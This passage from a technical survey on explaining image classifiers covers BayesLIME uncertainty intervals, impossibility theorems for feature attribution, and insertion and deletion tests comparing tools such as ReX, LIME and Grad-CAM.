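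More queries do not remove the misfit itself. The estimated standard deviation of the error is 0.31 after one round and 0.25 after 100, and it would stay at 0.25 with further rounds. Readers of the intervals should therefore look at the error too. Slack and colleagues summarise it by the posterior density of the error at zero, which is higher when the surrogate fits better. This density is hard to interpret because it is not a probability and its value depends on the units of the output. For the four-pixel classifier it is about 1.6, but it would be 0.016 for the same fit if the outputs were recorded as percentages. R-squared does not depend on the units.

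### How many more mutants to query

The width of the interval shrinks at a predictable rate, so a short first run is enough to estimate the cost of a more precise explanation. If a fair coin decides whether each superpixel is visible, the variance of its visibility is 1/4. N mutants with an average weight of w̄ then leave a coefficient with a posterior variance of about 4τ²/(Nw̄). Setting 1.96 standard deviations equal to the desired half-width h and subtracting the S mutants already queried gives the number still needed:

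G = 4τ² / (w̄ × (h/1.96)²) − S

Slack and colleagues call the corresponding quantity in their formula the width of the interval, but the algebra shows that it is the half-width, the distance from the centre to one end. Someone who enters the full width will stop with an interval twice as wide as intended. For the four-pixel classifier, τ² is about 1/16, so a half-width of 0.05 requires about 384 mutants, or 284 more after a first run of 100. A half-width of 0.01 requires about 9,600.

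The formula does not include the number of superpixels, although that number can affect the misfit. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, derive a bound that grows in proportion to the number of superpixels. The two results are compatible because their bound limits the combined error of all the coefficients, while the formula above concerns one coefficient at a time. Their proof also assumes that the classifier is linear with random noise added, which is not true of any deep network.

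The estimate can fail badly if the classifier's output barely varies across the first run. Take a detector that gives its label only when five particular superpixels are all visible. A random mutant keeps the label with probability 1/32, so there is a 53% chance that 20 mutants all lose it. The outputs, coefficients and errors are then all zero. With a weak prior on the error variance, BayesLIME would report near-certainty that no superpixel matters, and the formula would give zero as the number of further mutants needed. A milder form of this problem can occur with a network that returns probabilities, if nearly all half-masked pictures get similar, low scores. Checking that the first run includes some mutants with a high score for the label helps to catch the problem.

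### Querying where the surrogate is most uncertain

BayesLIME can also choose which mutants to query. In what Slack and colleagues call focused sampling, it starts with a small random set, fits the surrogate, and generates a large pool of candidate masks without running the classifier on them. It then favours the candidates for which the surrogate's prediction is least certain, queries a batch of these, refits and repeats. The variance of the prediction for a mask z is proportional to

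(1 + zᵀVz) × τ²

Because τ² is the same for every candidate, the ranking depends only on zᵀVz. V depends only on the masks already queried and their weights, not on the classifier's outputs. Focused sampling therefore prioritises combinations of superpixels that earlier masks covered poorly, and it cannot target those where the classifier departs from a linear formula. With a fixed rule for picking the top candidates, one could plan the whole sequence of masks before running the classifier.

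This also limits how many queries focused sampling can save. Once there are many more mutants than superpixels, masking each superpixel by a fair coin flip is close to the best design for a linear surrogate. With 20 superpixels and equal weights, an ideal set of masks would reduce the variance of a coefficient by about 5% if the surrogate has no intercept, and not at all if it has one. The gain is larger when there are few mutants, because a small random set is uneven. With 100 mutants and 20 superpixels, this raises the variance by roughly a quarter, so focused sampling probably helps mainly when the budget is small. Slack and colleagues found on image data that focused sampling reached a good explanation with fewer queries than random sampling, although the size of the saving depends on the measure they use.

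Chugh and colleagues criticise focused sampling because the ranking also leaves out the candidate's own kernel weight, so BayesLIME may query masks that get little weight in the fit. Their method, EAGLE, ranks candidates by w(z) × zᵀVz, and they prove that this choice reduces the uncertainty of the coefficients most in a single step. They tested it on 50 ImageNet photographs, using the network VGG-16 and 50 superpixels, and on 50 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a small network and 20 superpixels. Each method could query 500 mutants. To shrink the posterior as much as BayesLIME did with all 500, EAGLE needed 390 on ImageNet and 380 on MNIST, which is 22% and 24% fewer.

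That comparison favours EAGLE because its measure, D-efficiency, is the reduction in the volume of the posterior, which EAGLE maximises at each step. The measure also counts highly weighted mutants for more. It does not measure how close EAGLE's coefficients are to the ones that unlimited mutants would give. Chugh and colleagues also report that a stronger prior always raised D-efficiency on tabular data. A stronger prior adds no information about the classifier, so a narrow interval does not by itself indicate a good explanation.

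Choosing mutants takes time too. Chugh and colleagues found that, on a table of criminal records with a fast classifier, LIME took 0.11 seconds with 500 queries, EAGLE took 8.2 and BayesLIME took 14.6. LIME could have queried many thousands of random mutants in the time BayesLIME took to select 500. Selection is worthwhile only if each query is slow or costs money, as with a commercial classifier that charges per picture.

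### Whether the intervals are calibrated

A 95% interval is calibrated if it contains the true value in 95% of cases. Nobody knows the true importance of a superpixel in a photograph, so Slack and colleagues substituted the coefficient they got by running the same method with 10,000 mutants. They then counted how often intervals computed from a modest number of mutants contained that coefficient. They report that the intervals were well calibrated.

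This was to be expected for BayesLIME, even though the model's assumption of normal noise is false. Regression intervals usually have the wrong width when the errors are larger for extreme values of a feature. A superpixel has no extreme values because it is either visible or masked, and when a fair coin decides which, both states are equally far from the average. With equal weights and many mutants, the interval therefore has the right width whatever the shape of the misfit. LIME's kernel changes this only slightly, because it gives most mutants of a photograph broadly similar weights.

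The argument is less reassuring for BayesSHAP. With 20 superpixels, a mutant that shows only one of them, or all but one, has about 48,600 times the weight of a mutant that shows ten. If a fair coin flip decided whether to show each superpixel, a handful of mutants could dominate the fit, so calibration would depend on drawing the masks in a way that suits the weights.

The test shows that BayesLIME predicts the result it would get with more mutants, so a user can tell whether a longer run is likely to change the explanation. But the short and long runs use the same kernel, superpixels, masking value and linear formula, so any distortion these cause affects both coefficients and cannot be detected by comparing them.

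### What the interval leaves out

*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies three sources of uncertainty in LIME: the random draw of mutants, the settings for sample size and proximity, and variation in how credible the explanations are across inputs. It examines the first by running LIME repeatedly on the same input and the second by changing the settings. A credible interval accounts for the random draw of mutants but treats the settings as fixed.

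The four-pixel classifier shows how much the settings can matter. The interval for pixel a, from 0.72 to 0.77, excludes both its coefficient under LIME's default kernel (0.93) and its Shapley value (0.67), although neither of these has any sampling error. The interval covers only one definition of importance, not the full range of reasonable answers about pixel a.

Segmentation can change a coefficient even more, as Garreau and Mardaoui's example showed, and the interval does not reflect this either. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) explains that the regression uses a record of which superpixels were visible or masked, not the picture itself, and that the posterior describes only the regression. The interval also omits the effect of the masking value, which changes the pictures but not the record.

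A narrow interval also does not mean that a linear surrogate was suitable. The earlier two-pixel classifier gives its label when both pixels are visible or both are masked. Both pixels therefore matter, but 1,600 mutants give coefficients of about zero with intervals of roughly −0.05 to 0.05, which seem like strong evidence that neither does. The only sign of the problem is the error's standard deviation of 0.5, which is as large as the output's. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of networks that predict how authentic people find an image, sensibly measures the surrogate's fit for each image and takes it into account when interpreting the LIME map.

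The practical remedy for the other omissions is to repeat the explanation with different kernels, segmentations and masking values and report how much the coefficients change. This gives a range for each coefficient but no probability for that range, because there is no natural distribution over segmentations to average over.

Conformal prediction offers a different kind of probability. It uses held-out examples to set a threshold that keeps a procedure's error rate on new examples from the same source below a chosen level, without assuming normal errors. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) applies it to image regions that are sufficient to keep the label, and notes that earlier conformal work on the uncertainty of explanations mostly concerned tabular data. Conformal prediction is better suited to sufficiency than to coefficients, because running the classifier shows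 whether a region kept the label. However, the guarantee is an average over many pictures and still holds only for the chosen masking value.

### When the classifier itself is Bayesian

BayesLIME explains a classifier whose weights are fixed. A Bayesian neural network has a posterior distribution over its weights, because the training data don't fully determine them. Each draw from this posterior gives a different network, which may use different parts of the image.

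Peltola's KL-LIME fits a separate surrogate to each draw of the network's weights. It chooses the coefficients that minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over mutants of the picture. This divergence measures the information lost by using the surrogate's probabilities in place of the network's. The average of the fitted coefficients is the explanation, and their spread shows how much it depends on the uncertain weights. Peltola demonstrated the method on a network that had to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, approximating the posterior with 100 runs in which random parts of the network were switched off and fitting each surrogate on 1,000 mutants. For an 8 that the network took for a 3, the left side of the upper loop counted towards 8 and had the greatest spread, while the right-hand parts counted towards 3. The surrogate recovered at most about 85% of the information that the pixels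 provided, so here too the spread does not measure all of the misfit.

Afrabandpey, Peltola and colleagues (2019), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Model Interpretability in Bayesian Framework*, compared such explanations early and late in training. Early on, the upper loop counted as evidence for a 3 in some draws and for an 8 in others. In the fully trained network, the draws largely matched on which parts indicated which digit and differed mostly in how strongly.

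More mutants would not have removed the early disagreement, because it comes from the network. The width of BayesLIME's interval, by contrast, shrinks towards zero with enough mutants, even if another training run would have given the network quite different weights. *Explainable Bayesian deep learning through input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) uses no surrogate. Its networks are structured so that the coefficients for one input can be computed exactly, and draws from the posterior over the weights give the credible intervals.

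Other recent work explains the uncertainty of a prediction, which is a separate task. *ConformaDecompose* (2026) distinguishes using uncertainty to explain a model's behaviour from assessing how uncertain an explanation is. *Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (2025) does the former, looking for concepts that characterise the ImageNet pictures on which a classifier's predictions are uncertain. BayesLIME's intervals can be narrow even when the classifier's prediction is very uncertain, and wide when the prediction is certain.

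## Mathematical results on what attributions can tell us

BayesLIME's intervals estimate the coefficients that LIME would reach with unlimited mutants. Those limiting coefficients have an exact formula, so we can prove what they do and don't reveal about a classifier. Other theorems apply to many attribution methods at once, and some show that no method of a given kind can reliably answer certain questions.

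### Where LIME's coefficients settle

Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's coefficients for an image converge as the number of mutants grows. The proof assumes that the classifier's output stays within fixed bounds, as a probability always does, that a fair coin decides whether each superpixel is visible, and that the regression has no ridge penalty. The classifier doesn't have to be smooth, or even a neural network. The limit for superpixel j is

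βⱼ = (σ₁F + σ₂Fⱼ + σ₃ Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ) / c

Here F is the average, over all masks, of the kernel weight times the classifier's output. Fⱼ is the same average, except that masks hiding superpixel j contribute zero. The remaining constants depend only on the number of superpixels and the kernel width. With 60 superpixels, two classifiers therefore get the same explanation whenever they have the same 61 averages, although a classifier could respond differently to each of about 10¹⁸ masks.

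The theorem also gives a sufficient number of mutants, but this number is far too conservative to use. It grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and with e^(4/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. The four-pixel classifier returns its label when pixel a and at least one of b and c are visible. For this classifier with equal weights, the theorem requires about 9 × 10¹³ mutants to bring all the coefficients within 0.05 of their limits with 95% probability. BayesLIME's formula required 384 for a single coefficient. For 60 superpixels and the default kernel, the theorem requires about 10⁵⁰. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that the bound is poor when there are many superpixels or the kernel is narrow. In their test on a handwritten digit, runs with 1,000 mutants and the default ridge penalty already agreed well with the predicted limits.

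### Checking the theory on four pixels

Two of their results together predict the four-pixel classifier's coefficients. With equal weights, LIME gives each of the p superpixels that a detector needs a coefficient of 1/2^(p−1), as an earlier section described. LIME is also linear in the classifier, meaning that if the output is a sum of simpler functions, the coefficients are the sums of those functions' coefficients.

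If each letter is 1 when its pixel is visible and 0 when it is masked, the classifier's output is ab + ac − abc. Subtracting abc keeps the output at 1 when all three pixels are visible, since ab + ac would then equal 2.

| Term | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| ac | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| −abc | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Total | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

These are the coefficients that the regression on all 16 masks gave. The general formula also reproduces the earlier values for the default kernel.

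Shapley values differ from LIME's coefficients because the Shapley rule divides each term of the same decomposition equally among its pixels. The term abc therefore contributes 1/3 to each pixel instead of 1/4, and the totals are 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0. Shapley values always add up to the change in output between the blank picture and the full one, which is 1 here, whereas LIME's coefficients add up to 1.25. Whether the impossibility theorems below apply to LIME as written depends on this difference.

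### Linear classifiers and integrated gradients

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Garreau and Mardaoui show that, for such a classifier, a superpixel's LIME coefficient does not depend on the kernel width. It equals the sum, over the superpixel's pixels, of the weight times the difference between the pixel's value and its masking value.

LIME's default masking replaces each superpixel with its mean colour, so the formula gives an exact version of the earlier blue-sky problem. If a linear classifier gives every pixel in a superpixel the same weight, the differences from the mean colour cancel out and the superpixel's coefficient is zero, even when its colours vary.

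The formula also connects LIME with integrated gradients, a method from 2017. That method averages the gradient at each pixel over small steps along a straight line from a reference picture to the photograph, then multiplies the average by the change in the pixel's value. Garreau and Mardaoui replaced a network with the linear function whose coefficients are these average gradients. For that function, LIME's coefficient for a superpixel equals the sum of the integrated gradients over its pixels.

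For a real network, this is only an approximation, so they tested it on 1,000 pictures per network. They took the top five superpixels under each method and divided the number in both lists by the number in either. For CIFAR-10 networks, the average was 0.99 with one hidden layer and 0.71 with twelve. On larger photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for InceptionV3, compared with 0.05 for a random choice. A value of 0.35 means the lists share two or three of their five superpixels. This overlap is well above chance, but one method is still a poor substitute for the other on a large network.

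The connection disappears when the classifier is not smooth. Random forests have a gradient of zero everywhere, so integrated gradients gives every pixel zero, while LIME may not. The two methods can differ even when the classifier is smooth. If a, b and c in ab + ac − abc are brightness values between 0 and 1, integrated gradients from a black picture gives the Shapley values, not LIME's coefficients.

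### Why complete and linear attributions can fail

Users often want to know something that the scores do not measure directly, such as whether brightening a region would make the label more likely. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) examine whether users can infer such things from attributions. Their tasks include recourse (finding a change that improves the output) and identifying spurious features, which the classifier should not be using.

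The theorems cover methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the classifier's output for the picture minus its output for a baseline, such as a black picture or an average over many pictures. A method is linear if it has the property described above for LIME's coefficients. Suppose a classifier adds up a separate function of each feature, and the method, when applied to any one of these functions, gives credit only to that function's feature. Completeness and linearity then fix each feature's score as its function's value at the picture minus that function's value at the baseline.

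An example with one feature shows what goes wrong. The feature is the brightness of a superpixel, which is 0.6 in the picture and 0 in the baseline.

| Brightness | 0 (baseline) | 0.6 (the picture) | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of classifier A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Output of classifier B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Any complete method gives the superpixel a score of 0.6 for both classifiers, but brightening it slightly helps with A and ruins the result with B. A user who has only the score must treat the two cases alike. If the user answers "brighten it" with probability p, the answer is right with probability p for A and 1 − p for B. These probabilities always add up to 1, so the user cannot beat a coin flip on both classifiers. In the theorems, "no better than guessing" has this worst-case meaning, and the score may still be useful for some classifiers.

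The argument needs a class of classifiers rich enough to include both A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues consider this a moderate requirement that neural networks easily meet. The requirement fails if the user knows more about the classifier. For example, if the user knew that the output could only rise steadily or fall steadily with brightness, they could correctly take a positive score as a reason to brighten.

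The result does not apply to plain gradients, because they are not complete. For a small enough change to one feature, the sign of the gradient correctly gives the direction in which the output changes, but it does not show how small the change must be. Running the classifier on the changed image also avoids the problem. A single run at a brightness of 0.7 distinguishes A from B. Trying one brighter and one darker version of each of 60 superpixels takes 120 runs, far fewer than LIME's default 1,000. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that users should define their task concretely, because repeated runs designed for that task can then outperform more complicated attribution methods.

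### Whether LIME and sufficient sets escape

The preprint *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) does not include LIME among the methods that are both complete and linear. This is correct, since LIME is linear but not complete. Its coefficients for the four-pixel classifier add up to 1.25 instead of 1.

However, the proof needs only classifiers that add up separate functions of the features, and for these classifiers LIME is as uninformative as SHAP. Showing a superpixel changes their output by the same amount whatever else is visible, so the linear surrogate fits perfectly and each coefficient equals that amount. With black as the masking value, LIME gives the superpixel 0.6 for both A and B. The theorem's conclusion therefore extends to LIME, although the theorem as stated does not cover it.

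The problem is more general, because A and B return the same output for every mutant. Mutants contain the superpixel only at a brightness of 0 or 0.6, so their outputs don't depend on how the classifier behaves at 0.7. RISE, Kernel SHAP, DeepCover and ReX must therefore explain A and B identically, apart from random variation, if they use the same masking value.

People who use masking methods more often want to know whether the classifier depends on a region at all. The mutants contain evidence about this, but the scores can omit it. For example, the LIME coefficients and Shapley values are zero for the earlier two-pixel classifier, which gives its label when both pixels are visible or both are masked. They are also zero for a classifier that gives the label to every picture, although masking one pixel of the full picture changes the label only for the first classifier.

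A sufficient set has no scores to add up, so completeness does not apply to it and the theorems do not cover it. Calling a set sufficient means only that the classifier keeps the label when every pixel outside the set is masked, which a single run can confirm. If also masking one pixel from the set changes the label, the classifier responds to that pixel in at least one mutant.

As with the cowboy hat, the set proves nothing about the pixels outside it. Both of the two-pixel classifiers just described give the label to a blank picture, so both have an empty minimal sufficient set, and the set cannot distinguish them either. The 2021 definition of responsibility can distinguish them because it starts from the full picture. It gives each pixel a responsibility of 1 for the classifier that depends on the pixels and 0 for the one that ignores them. The theorems don't cover sufficient-set explanations,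 because these identify pixels that are enough to produce the label, not the pixels the classifier depends on. Someone who uses them to judge dependence has the same problem as before.

### Stable attributions and useful ones

Researchers often want similar pictures to have similar explanations. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that this can conflict with recourse. They call an attribution recourse sensitive if it points towards a change that achieves the user's goal whenever the user can make such a change. They call it robust if it varies continuously with the input.

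Their example is an automated check that accepts a profile picture only if there is enough contrast between the person and the background. Let t be the person's brightness minus the background's. Suppose the check requires t to be at least 0.2 or at most −0.2, and the user can change t by up to 0.25. At t = 0.1 the user has to raise it, because −0.2 is out of reach, and at t = −0.1 the user has to lower it. In between, at least one direction works, so a useful attribution must point up or down. But a continuous attribution that is positive at 0.1 and negative at −0.1 has to be zero somewhere in between, where it gives the user no direction even though the check rejects the picture.

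The general theorem applies to goals that depend only on the classifier's outputs before and after the change. For any limit on how far the user can move, there is a continuous classifier for which no attribution is both recourse sensitive and robust. This conflict can arise with quadratic functions but not with linear ones. Fokkema and colleagues also construct cases in which LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients) fail to provide recourse.

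The conflict depends on the user as well as the classifier. If the user in the example could change t by only 0.15, no change would give a picture near t = 0 the desired classification. The attribution could then take any value there, including zero, so a continuous attribution would exist.

Fokkema and colleagues suggest allowing several attributions for one input, so that a picture with t = 0 gets both "brighten the person" and "darken the person". The argument for extracting several sufficient sets from one photograph is similar. Their result also means that a sudden change in the explanation between two similar pictures is not necessarily an error, because the best available advice may have changed.

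### Groups of features and groups of models

The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues rely on functions that can bend many times. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that a linear attribution cannot model even very simple functions with only one group of correlated features, and presents this as the more surprising result. LIME's poor fit to a detector that needs three superpixels at once shows how a list of separate scores can fail to describe a simple function.

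*Sum-of-Parts* also proves a positive result for attributions that score groups of features. For the four-pixel classifier, scores of 1 for {a, b}, 1 for {a, c} and −1 for {a, b, c} reproduce the output on all 16 masks, if each score counts only when the whole group is visible. No scores for the four individual pixels can do this. But d features have 2^d possible groups, so a practical method has to choose a few of them.

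*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that scores add up. The proof requires only the Rashomon property, which means that equally good models can rank the features differently.

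Two equally accurate networks might recognise cats in different ways, one mainly from the ears and the other mainly from the tail. A faithful ranking puts the ears first for one network and the tail first for the other, while a stable ranking must be the same for both. A ranking can therefore be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the ears and tail unordered. *The Attribution Impossibility* describes its contribution as finding the right abstraction, not a difficult proof. It includes a version of the proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. This makes a logical error very unlikely, but it cannot show that a particular group of image classifiers has the Rashomon property.

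The result matters most to someone who wants to learn which features are generally useful for recognising cats. When explaining one fixed network, it is unreasonable to expect the explanation to stay the same for other networks, since a faithful explanation should change when the network does.

### The assumptions behind additive scores

Sarpong and Commey published a taxonomy in July 2026 that classifies additive attribution methods by five choices:

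- the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent
- the reference with which a method compares the picture
- the path along which it adds up gradients
- the distribution of the altered inputs, which defines what counts as local for LIME and RISE
- the conservation rule, which governs how some methods pass the output back through a network's layers

Covert, Lundberg and Lee identified three choices for methods that remove features, and this list extends them to cover gradient methods. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. They recommend publishing these assumptions with the heat map and provide a ten-item checklist for doing so.

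The choice of value function can change which pixels receive credit. Suppose that two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness and the classifier reads only the left one. If a method replaces masked pixels with a fixed value, the right pixel has a Shapley value of zero. If it instead averages over the likely values of the masked pixels given the visible ones, seeing the right pixel reveals the left one, and the two share the credit equally. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent. Using a fixed value is better for finding which pixels the classifier reads, while averaging is better for finding which pixels carry information about its output.

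Their summary of Bilodeau and colleagues is too broad. They write that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that this makes disagreement between methods mathematically unavoidable. But SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both completeness and linearity. The theorems show that these methods may still fail at a user's task, which does not imply that methods must disagree.

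### From possible failures to frequent ones

Some of these results, including LIME's limit formula, hold for an ImageNet network as well as for four pixels. The formula is this general because it assumes almost nothing about the classifier. The impossibility theorems are also certain, but they only establish that misleading classifiers exist. Whoever writes such a proof is free to choose classifier B, whereas training selects networks for accuracy, and the proofs don't show how many trained networks behave like B near an ordinary photograph. The results for linear classifiers don't settle this either, given how far LIME and integrated gradients diverged on InceptionV3. Estimating how many trained networks behave this way takes experiments, and Bilodeau and colleagues ran some alongside their proofs, including tests of LIME.

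## Tests that mask pixels: explanation size, insertion and deletion

Ordinary photographs have no known correct explanation to compare an attribution map with, so most experiments test the map using the classifier itself. They mask or uncover pixels in the order a method ranks them and record the classifier's output.

### Three scores for one ranking

The simplest score is explanation size, which is the share of pixels that must be visible for the original label to return when a fully masked picture is uncovered from the highest-ranked pixels down. For the insertion score, the uncovering continues until the whole picture is visible, and the score is the area under the curve of the class probability against the share of visible pixels. The deletion score is the same kind of area, but the test starts from the full picture and masks the highest-ranked pixels first. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced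 the insertion and deletion scores with RISE. A ranking that puts the influential pixels first should have a small size, a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

The four-pixel classifier from the earlier sections returns its label when pixel a and at least one of b and c are visible. If a method ranks the pixels in the order a, b, c, d, the output during insertion is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The trapezoid rule joins these points with straight lines and gives an area of (0/2 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1/2) / 4, or 0.625. During deletion the output is 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, and the area is 0.125.

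| Order | Size | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| a, d, b, c | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| b, c, a, d | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| d, b, c, a | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Average of all 24 orders | 0.73 | 0.396 | 0.396 |

The order a, d, b, c puts the irrelevant pixel, d, second, but its deletion score is as good as that of a, b, c, d. Masking a is enough to change the classifier's label, so the order of the remaining pixels cannot affect the score. The order d, b, c, a, which DeepCover would produce using its counts as printed, does badly on all three measures.

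Size and insertion contain the same information in this example. If the output is always 0 or 1 and the label stays once it has returned, the insertion score for four pixels is 1.125 minus the size. For a photograph with 50,176 pixels, it is practically 1 minus the size. The relationship is weaker when the output is a probability, but doing well on both measures is still closer to passing one test than two.

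A random pixel order has the same average score on insertion and deletion if both tests use the same masking value, because both show the classifier a random set of pixels at each size k. This average is a useful reference point because a deletion score of 0.3 could be good for one classifier and worse than random for another.

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) averages the outputs after each step instead of using the trapezoid rule. Averaging would give 0.75 and 0 for the order a, b, c, d. On a full-size photograph, the two methods differ by at most 0.00001.

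### DeepCover's and BayLIME's results

Sun and colleagues tested DeepCover on 1,000 random ImageNet pictures with the network VGG16. DeepCover restored the label with no more than 10% of the pixels in nearly 40% of the pictures, which they describe as twice as good as the second-best method, extremal perturbations. They also masked top-ranked pixels until the label changed. With DeepCover's ranking, masking at most 2% of the pixels changed the label in 60% of the pictures, while extremal perturbations needed 4% of the pixels to change the label in as many pictures.

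The comparison favours DeepCover in two ways. DeepCover creates its mutants with the background colour that its definition of a sufficient set requires, while extremal perturbations blur the surroundings. DeepCover can also select individual pixels, while extremal perturbations look for smoothly shaped regions, which will usually include some pixels that the classifier doesn't need. Sun and colleagues call size a proxy for quality and warn that a smaller explanation is not necessarily better.

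The 2% result is also hard to interpret without a random order for comparison. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, 2% is about 1,000 pixels. If these are scattered, masking them adds a pattern of dots that may change the network's output even if the pixels underneath were unimportant.

Zhao and colleagues used insertion and deletion to test whether a Grad-CAM prior improves BayLIME. They ran BayLIME, LIME and Kernel SHAP with 50, 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 mutants on InceptionV3, Xception and ResNet-50, using 1,000 random ImageNet images for each number of mutants. Grad-CAM does not use mutants, so its scores stayed constant. On InceptionV3, Grad-CAM did better than BayLIME only when there were fewer mutants than superpixels. BayLIME had the best average scores with about 100 to 400 mutants, and its lead over LIME shrank as the number of mutants increased.

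This agrees with the formula for the posterior mean, which gives the prior less weight as the number of mutants grows. The result also partly answers the objection that a bad prior could make BayLIME consistently wrong. Insertion and deletion run the classifier again and do not depend on the prior, so they would have exposed Grad-CAM maps that were misleading on average. The map for an individual image could still be misleading, and the prior adds little for someone who can run 500 mutants.

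### ReX on three networks

In a larger comparison for their 2026 paper, Chockler and colleagues ran ReX and up to eight other tools on the 12 combinations of three networks and four collections of pictures. The networks were ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, which are convolutional, and ViT, a vision transformer, which divides the picture into square patches and processes each patch as a unit. The collections were a small ImageNet validation set, VOC2012, ECSSD and the photographs with planted obstructions. Each tool ran with its default settings, and ReX's extraction procedure turned every tool's map into a sufficient set.

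The table gives some of the average results for ImageNet. Each cell contains the explanation size, insertion score and deletion score, in that order. GradientSHAP uses gradients to estimate Shapley values.

| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 0.03; 1.11; 0.34 | 0.17; 0.69; 0.20 | 0.03; 0.88; 0.35 |
| LIME | 0.06; 0.99; 0.33 | 0.22; 0.73; 0.17 | 0.05; 0.82; 0.47 |
| RISE | 0.10; 0.89; 0.37 | 0.34; 0.60; 0.17 | 0.06; 0.81; 0.51 |
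| Grad-CAM | 0.05; 1.01; 0.41 | 0.63; 0.29; 0.25 | 0.03; 0.86; 0.44 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.29; 0.65; 0.10 | 0.39; 0.56; 0.09 | 0.14; 0.71; 0.17 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.67; 0.25; 0.26 | 0.55; 0.35; 0.35 | 0.44; 0.40; 0.41 |

Some insertion scores exceed 1 because Chockler and colleagues divide each curve by the classifier's confidence in the full picture. If the confidence is 0.5 for the full picture and 0.8 when only the best pixels are visible, the curve reaches 1.6. This happens when the picture contains pixels that count against the label and the ranking puts them last. The division makes pictures more comparable, but gives those with low full-picture confidence a large influence on the average. If the confidence is 0.2 for the full picture and 0.9 for part of it, the curve reaches 4.5. The scores are therefore not comparable with those of papers that use plain probabilities.

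ReX found the smallest explanations in all 12 combinations. On the two convolutional networks they covered an average of 3–5% of the picture, which Chockler and colleagues give as the general result, but on ViT they covered 14–22%. Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP needed more than half the picture on ViT for all four collections.

ReX had the highest insertion score in seven combinations and LIME in the other five, so the results are less one-sided than the paper's claim that ReX outperforms the other tools on this measure. LIME scored highest on ViT with all four collections (by 0.74 to 0.69 on the obstructed photographs, for example) and on ConvNeXt with the obstructed photographs, where Grad-CAM also scored higher than ReX. On ViT, Grad-CAM had the largest explanations and the lowest insertion scores of any tool, although Chockler and colleagues name it among the best tools on that network.

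LIME can have larger explanations than ReX and still score higher on insertion. Explanation size depends only on when the label returns, while the insertion score also depends on the classifier's confidence at that point and how quickly it grows afterwards. ReX ranks pixels using only labels, while LIME fits its surrogate to probabilities, which probably helps it on the rest of the insertion curve.

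### Measures that match a method's own goal

The size and insertion tests favour ReX and DeepCover because both tools search for a small sufficient set of pixels, and both tests measure how soon the label or its probability returns as pixels are uncovered on a masked picture. ReX's small explanations therefore show that its search works, but not that its definition of an explanation is better than LIME's, because LIME's coefficients estimate average effects when about half of the picture is visible.

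Schinagl and colleagues go further and train a network, AHA, directly on insertion and deletion. AHA takes a picture and a class and outputs a map. During training, the map determines the order in which pixels are masked, the classifier scores the resulting pictures, and AHA's weights change to raise the insertion score and lower the deletion score. Sorting pixels normally hinders this kind of training, because a small change in a pixel's score either leaves the order unchanged or makes it jump. AHA replaces the sorted order with a soft version, in which a pixel can be partly in the top ten and partly outside it.

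On the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, AHA reached an insertion score of 0.611 and a deletion score of 0.138. Three extra training steps on each picture improved these to 0.649 and 0.122. The best competing method was TIS, which removes groups of patches and measures the effect, with 0.638 and 0.142. AHA's scores are good, but it was trained to optimise these two quantities.

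Schinagl and colleagues rank grid regions instead of single pixels during training because a network free to rank pixels could exploit fine-grained artefacts that target weaknesses of the classifier. Such a ranking can get excellent deletion scores by finding the pixels that confuse the classifier most, without showing what the classifier relied on in the original picture. They also found that an AHA network trained for one vision transformer transferred well to another on correctly classified pictures. This suggests that a good score comes largely from finding the object, which most accurate networks use, and depends little on how a particular network differs from others.

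### The dispute over deletion

Petsiuk and colleagues hold that a lower deletion score is better because, if a map has identified the cause of the label, removing that cause should quickly change the classifier's decision. Zhao and colleagues adopted the measure for the same reason.

Chockler and colleagues argue that this assumes a picture has only one explanation. If a classifier can recognise a starfish from any of four areas, it keeps the label until the test has damaged all of them, however accurately the map marks each one. For the starfish photograph in which they found four separate sufficient sets, ReX's map scored a very good 0.97 on insertion but 0.32 on deletion. A photograph of a bison with only one area of high responsibility scored 0.1 on deletion. They conclude that the deletion score reflects the classifier and the picture more than the explanation, and they do not use it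 to judge quality.

We can check the argument exactly on the earlier classifier, which returns its label when a and b are both visible or when c and d are.

| Order | Output during insertion | Insertion | Output during deletion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.625 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.625 |
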